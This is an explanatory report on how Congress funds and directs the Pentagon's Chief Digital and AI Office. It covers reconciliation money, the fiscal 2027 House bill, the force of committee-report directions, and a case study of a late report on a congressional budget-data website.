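The money in the table's last column comes from the July 2025 reconciliation law and did not pass through the subcommittee. The Armed Services committees drafted the law's defense part, which gave the department $156.2 billion. The appropriators added a "Mandatory" column to their own tables to track this money, but that column covers only the first part of the Pentagon's spending plan. It shows $275.0 million for JADC2 and nothing for the office's other lines. The $250.0 million for Alpha-1 and $5.0 million for Dem/Val appear in the R-1 three months later.

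Congress's negotiators cut $61.0 million from Alpha-1 because they thought the Pentagon had explained too little, but the reconciliation law added about four times as much. Alpha-1 ended up with $645.9 million, 46 percent more than the regular request. Cutting funds is the committees' main way of pressing for a better explanation, and it is much less effective when a program has other money.

The appropriators' complaints about reconciliation mostly concerned larger programs. The Pentagon assumed in its 2026 request that Congress would provide certain sums in the reconciliation bill (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the law that passed did not match those assumptions. The department identified $26.6 billion in resulting shortfalls, and the appropriators had only $8.4 billion above the request to cover them and everything else they wanted to add.

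They also objected that the department had not given them complete budget details for the $23 billion that the reconciliation law provided for Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that authorizers and appropriators disagreed with the Navy's plan to buy extra destroyers and a second Virginia-class submarine with reconciliation money, and that Congress put more regular funding into both than the Navy had requested.

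The objection that matters most to the CDAO is that the money will run out. The negotiators wrote that the military's problems would be hard to solve "without sustained funding through a predictable, annual appropriations process". The Senate committee returned to this point in its November 2026 draft for fiscal 2027, objecting to using one-time money for lasting needs.

The administration's main argument for reconciliation is that a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A regular spending bill normally needs 60 votes, so the majority party has to bargain with the minority, which usually wants more domestic spending in return for more defense spending. Through reconciliation, the administration could seek a large, fast increase, which the Pentagon described as "generational investments", without agreeing to more domestic spending.

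One-time money suits a data center or a factory, which costs the most in the year it is built. It is a poor way to pay for software licenses, because the bill comes every year and a command that has rebuilt its work around a program can't easily give it up.

Reconciliation provided almost half of JADC2's money in 2026, but for 2027 the Pentagon is requesting the whole $2,109.9 million in the regular bill. The request is about seven times the regular 2026 amount but less than four times the 2026 total, so comparing only the regular amounts overstates the line's growth. Alpha-1 would still depend on reconciliation for $500.0 million, about a third of its 2027 money.

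### Fiscal 2027: a House mark and no law

The full House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill on June 24, 2026, by a vote of 34 to 27. The bill provides $1.072 trillion in discretionary funding, which Congress sets each year, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). Of that, $221 billion is for research and development, according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release 1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026). Betty McCollum, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, called the total an "unprecedented sum" that came at the expense of areas such as education.

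The committee's announcement gives no figure for the CDAO, though it lists sums for several other technology organizations, including more than $1.7 billion for the Defense Innovation Unit and a related fund for fielding new technology. It also lists $250 million for "a modern, secure, and audit-ready financial management environment". That sounds like the financial part of Advana, the data platform that the Pentagon split up in January 2026, but the announcement does not assign the money to any office, so the $250 million should not count toward the committee's proposed funding for the CDAO.

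House Report 119-715, which accompanies the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 9495* (2026), contains the committee's marks. They should be compared with the office's regular request of $3,572.7 million, excluding the $500.0 million that the Pentagon wants from reconciliation. That money was never in the House bill, so including it would make the House appear to have cut it. The same mistake is possible with department-wide figures. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) gives a research request of $343.7 billion, but that includes reconciliation money, so not all of the gap between it and the House's $221 billion is a cut.

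Congress had not passed the bill when the Congressional Research Service reviewed it in the summer of 2026, and the Senate committee's draft came only in November, after the fiscal year had begun. None of the office's lines has a final 2027 amount. JADC2 could lose the most in the negotiations, since more than $1.8 billion of its request is growth over the regular 2026 amount, and "unjustified growth" is one of the committees' standard reasons for a cut.

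## Reading the House's directions and checking what was done

Between the funding tables, the House committee's reports contain many short passages. Some only praise a program or express concern. Others give an official a task, usually a report or briefing, with a deadline and a list of committees that should receive it. The department can decline to do what the committee "encourages" or "urges," but when the committee "directs" something, it expects an answer.

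### Why agencies follow directions that aren't law

A direction in a committee report is not part of the act. Section 8006 gives the funding tables legal force, but a request for a report normally has none. Agencies usually comply anyway, because the committee that made the request also drafts their next budget.

The committee sometimes uses that power openly. In its fiscal 2024 report, the House Appropriations Committee called it "inexcusable" that the department had not submitted several required reports, and proposed cutting $1 million from the immediate Office of the Secretary of Defense. The cut was only a warning, since the department's total request was $826 billion. The committee applies more pressure when it withholds part of a program's money until it gets an answer. In the same report, it barred the Space Force from committing more than 90 percent of the year's funding for a missile-tracking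 program until Congress received a study of a plan to cancel a warning satellite.

The department still misses deadlines. In June 2023 the committee was waiting for a report that Congress had requested with the 2021 act. The committee had also gone two years without a report on consultation with tribal nations, and it asked for both reports again.

Congress can also fund a stated purpose and not get what it wanted. In fiscal 2025 it gave the Navy $453.8 million for a planned fighter, the F/A-XX, and expected a development contract. The House Appropriations Committee and its Senate counterpart later wrote that the department had spent nearly all the money on contract extensions that did little for the program. They added $897.3 million for 2026 and directed the department to award the contract.

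### How a House direction reaches the final bill

A House report gives the view of one committee in one chamber. Its directions carry more weight once House and Senate negotiators accept them, which they usually do without repeating them. In the joint explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, the negotiators wrote that language in the House and Senate reports carries "the same weight" as their own, and that the department should comply with it unless the statement specifically contradicts it.

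A House direction therefore remains in effect if the 2026 statement never mentions it. If the negotiators repeat part of a direction for emphasis, the rest remains in effect too. To drop or change a direction, they normally name its heading and write that their text "replaces" it.

The F/A-XX passage is an example of a direction that changed. The House Appropriations Committee told the Navy to report on the program by August 12, 2025, almost six months before the bill became law. The negotiators replaced that passage, moved the deadline to 45 days after enactment (March 20, 2026), and added a spending plan to the report's required contents.

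The negotiators' final statement has some legal support of its own. The fiscal 2024 act passed as an amendment to another bill, H.R. 2882, without a formal conference committee. According to the explanatory text in the Congressional Record (2024), a provision gives the statement the same effect as a conference committee's statement in allocating funds and implementing the act.

Fiscal 2023 and 2025 need different treatment. For 2023, the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2023* lists a House committee report but only an explanatory statement for the Senate, so a reader has to compare the House report with the Senate statement and the final explanatory statement. For 2025, which was covered by a full-year continuing resolution, no final statement adopted the House's directions.

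### Finding the passages that name the office

The contents list of a House report is a poor guide to what the committee asked of the CDAO. The fiscal 2024 report gives the office tasks under headings that don't name it, such as "Digital Transformation" and "Practices: Flexibility and Accountability". Two of the passages also misname it as the "Chief Data and Artificial Intelligence" office or officer. A search for "Intelligence Office" finds both the correct and incorrect names.

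The table lists that report's research chapter's directions to the office. The dates are counted from enactment on March 23, 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2024 Defense Appropriations*). They apply if the negotiators kept the House's deadline.

| Purpose | Task | Reason the committee gave | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data platforms | CDAO to report on a strategy for a secure website with data on Defense Innovation Unit projects | Less reporting work and faster decisions | 60 days (May 22, 2024) |
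| Data platforms | CDAO to report on data sharing and on the use of a flexible type of software funding | To help judge whether to use that funding more widely | One year (March 23, 2025) |
| Data platforms | Research under secretary, with the CDAO and others, to report on a shared system for tracking defense technologies and companies | Too many separate innovation projects to follow | 90 days (June 21, 2024) |
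| AI use | CDAO and six other offices to report on who does what in digital work, including joint command and control | Unclear roles could undermine the new office | 120 days (July 21, 2024) |
| AI use | CDAO to expand virtual testing of autonomous systems, with added money | The department does not clearly describe their full cost and usefulness | None |

The negotiators rewrote the website direction. Readers can check the final 2024 statement to see whether the negotiators replaced any of the other four. Under the usual equal-weight rule, any direction they didn't replace still stands.

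The committee proposed an extra $50 million for the website pilot and other activities, but in these passages it required the CDAO only to report on progress, not to submit a spending plan. Elsewhere in the same chapter, it proposed $100 million for biotechnology manufacturing and required a spending plan at least 30 days before the department committed any of the money.

In its main workforce direction that year, the committee told the Secretary of Defense to produce, within 120 days, a plan with goals and measures for adopting automation and AI, and a forecast of the staff savings. It also proposed cutting the civilian workforce budget by $1.1 billion. According to the Congressional Record, a member presenting the bill on the House floor described the CDAO's $751 million as part of the same effort. The member also said that no one would be fired, since some parts of the department were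 losing as many as 14 percent of their staff through attrition. The CDAO had no reporting task under the workforce heading, but the committee clearly expected the office's tools to help replace manual work.

The 2024 committee made two software requests to officials outside the CDAO. It encouraged the military services to consider commercial products for writing contracts, and it directed the Chief Information Officer to report on faster security approvals for new software.

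### The other years

The fiscal 2023 House report, dated June 24, 2022, may list both directions and funding under the names of the CDAO's predecessors, so a search should include the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service and Advana.

The House Appropriations Committee's report for fiscal 2025 covers the office on page 236. That passage is the best record of what the committee wanted from the office that year, though the department had less reason to treat it as binding.

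The fiscal 2026 House report has no heading that names the CDAO, but as the 2024 headings show, the committee may still have given the office work to do. One place to look is the passage on the Defense Innovation Unit and its "community of entities", since the committee had listed the CDAO among the department's innovation organizations two years earlier.

The 2026 report includes a passage that a reader could easily mistake for a direction to CDAO about buying commercial software. Under the heading "Leveraging Commercial Defense Acquisition Software-as-Service", the committee complained that the government still tracks its suppliers with old, disconnected systems. It wanted fixed-price commercial software that combines defense and commercial data, uses AI and automates reporting. Some program managers already had such tools, but the committee thought scattered purchases limited their effect.

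The committee urged the Secretary of the Navy to explore using the software across the whole organization, and directed the secretary to report within 90 days of enactment, or by May 4, 2026. The report was to list the supply-chain systems that program managers use and the planned funding for each, and to include a plan for moving to commercial products.

The general section of the joint statement replaces several House passages printed near the one on software, including those on munitions and Golden Dome, but does not mention the software passage. Unless the negotiators dealt with it in a later section, the Navy still had to report. Either way, the passage does not belong on a list of the CDAO's tasks, and a missing report would be evidence about the Navy's compliance, not the CDAO's.

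House Report 119-715 contains the committee's directions for fiscal 2027, but there is no final statement to compare them with. The department may start work on the directions early to keep the committee's goodwill, but the negotiators can still change or drop any of them.

### A website for budget data

Readers can trace the website direction from the House report to the department's answer. It began as part of a plan to give the Defense Innovation Unit more money under looser rules. The House committee proposed putting $649.8 million of the unit's funding into the software pilot category that the CDAO's Enterprise Platforms line later used. The category gives managers more freedom but makes it harder for Congress to see what each dollar is for.

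To solve this, the committee directed the CDAO to work with the unit's director to plan a secure website where congressional staff could follow the projects. The site would also let officials approve decisions quickly and record them. The committee wanted the department to label individual decisions and transactions so Congress could see how the flexible money was being used.

The final direction kept most of the House report's wording, including the request for a "development, data, and deployment strategy" for an "appropriately secure web interface". That is strong evidence that the direction began in the House. The negotiators kept the 60-day deadline but expanded the subject from one unit's projects to budget and acquisition data in general, added the Pentagon comptroller to the officials involved, and asked whether any budget policies were obstacles. The CDAO quoted these three changes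 at the start of its answer, the Department of Defense's *Creation of a Congressional Budget and Acquisition Data Web Interface* (2024).

The report was due on May 22, 2024. The CDAO's answer is dated October 2024, with no day given, so by that date it was between 132 and 162 days late. Congress may have received it after the date on the report.

The office concluded that a department-wide website was feasible and proposed to build on tools it already had. It was working with the comptroller to put more budget data on Advana and deliver it faster. It had also sent a team to interview congressional staff and watch how they work, which it called a "discovery sprint". The team would then write a report recommending what to build and who should have access to which data.

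Meanwhile, the Defense Innovation Unit was testing an automated dashboard to replace the data it sent to the committees by hand. Any future version of the website would have to meet federal cloud-security standards for sensitive but unclassified information, and users would need strong multi-factor authentication to log in.

Asked about policy barriers, the CDAO said in one sentence that there were currently no significant ones, so budget rules would be a weak excuse for any later delay. But more than six months after the act became law, the office was still finding out what congressional staff needed, and the public version of its answer contains no cost estimate, schedule or launch date. Some of those details may be in the parts the Pentagon blacked out, which include much of the section on building the site. The Pentagon cited an exemption for internal deliberations and a law that protects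 certain technical data.

On a strict reading, the department complied with the direction, but late. Congress had asked for a strategy and received an outline of one. Congress had not ordered the department to finish the website, so the lack of a launch date is not a failure to comply.

Later budget documents suggest the underlying problem remained. In June 2025 the House committee complained that it could not examine up-to-date spending data alongside a full budget request, mainly because the request was late, which a website could not have fixed. The 2026 negotiators' complaint was closer to the website's purpose. They wrote that the subcommittees spend significant time waiting for details to support the department's requests to move money. They also told the department to provide comprehensive spending data within 60 days.

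None of those passages mentions the website, so they do not show whether congressional staff got access to it. The findings report would be better evidence, as would the one-year report due in March 2025, if the negotiators kept that requirement. The breakup of Advana in January 2026 may also have changed the plan, because the CDAO had intended to use that platform for much of the data.

A reader can check other directions the same way, by calculating the due date from the day of enactment and then looking for a released report, for example on the website of Washington Headquarters Services, the Pentagon support agency that posted the CDAO's answer. Many reports never become public, so failing to find one does not prove that the department ignored the request. The following year's committee report may show whether it did, if the committee repeats the direction, complains about a missing answer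 or cuts money because of it.

### Directions from the Armed Services Committee

Many directions to the CDAO come from the House Armed Services Committee, which uses almost the same language as the appropriators. Its June 2026 package of amendments on cyber and technology includes the briefing on commercial weather data and two other requests that involve the office. One would have the Secretary of Defense, with the CDAO, explain how the department uses open-weight AI models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run. The other would have the CDAO report on how it gathers workers' views while AI systems are being introduced and afterward.

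The appropriators did not write these requests, though the requests are easy to mistake for their directions because they concern AI use and the workforce. A missing answer would not show that the CDAO had disobeyed the subcommittee that drafts its funding.

The bill number is the safest way to tell an authorization report from an appropriations report. The weather-data request belongs with H.R. 8800, the fiscal 2027 authorization bill, while the House appropriators' report for that year accompanies H.R. 9495. Who must be briefed can also indicate the source, since an instruction to brief only the House Committee on Armed Services did not come from the appropriators. The phrase "congressional defense committees" doesn't show the source, because it covers both the Armed Services and the Appropriations committees.
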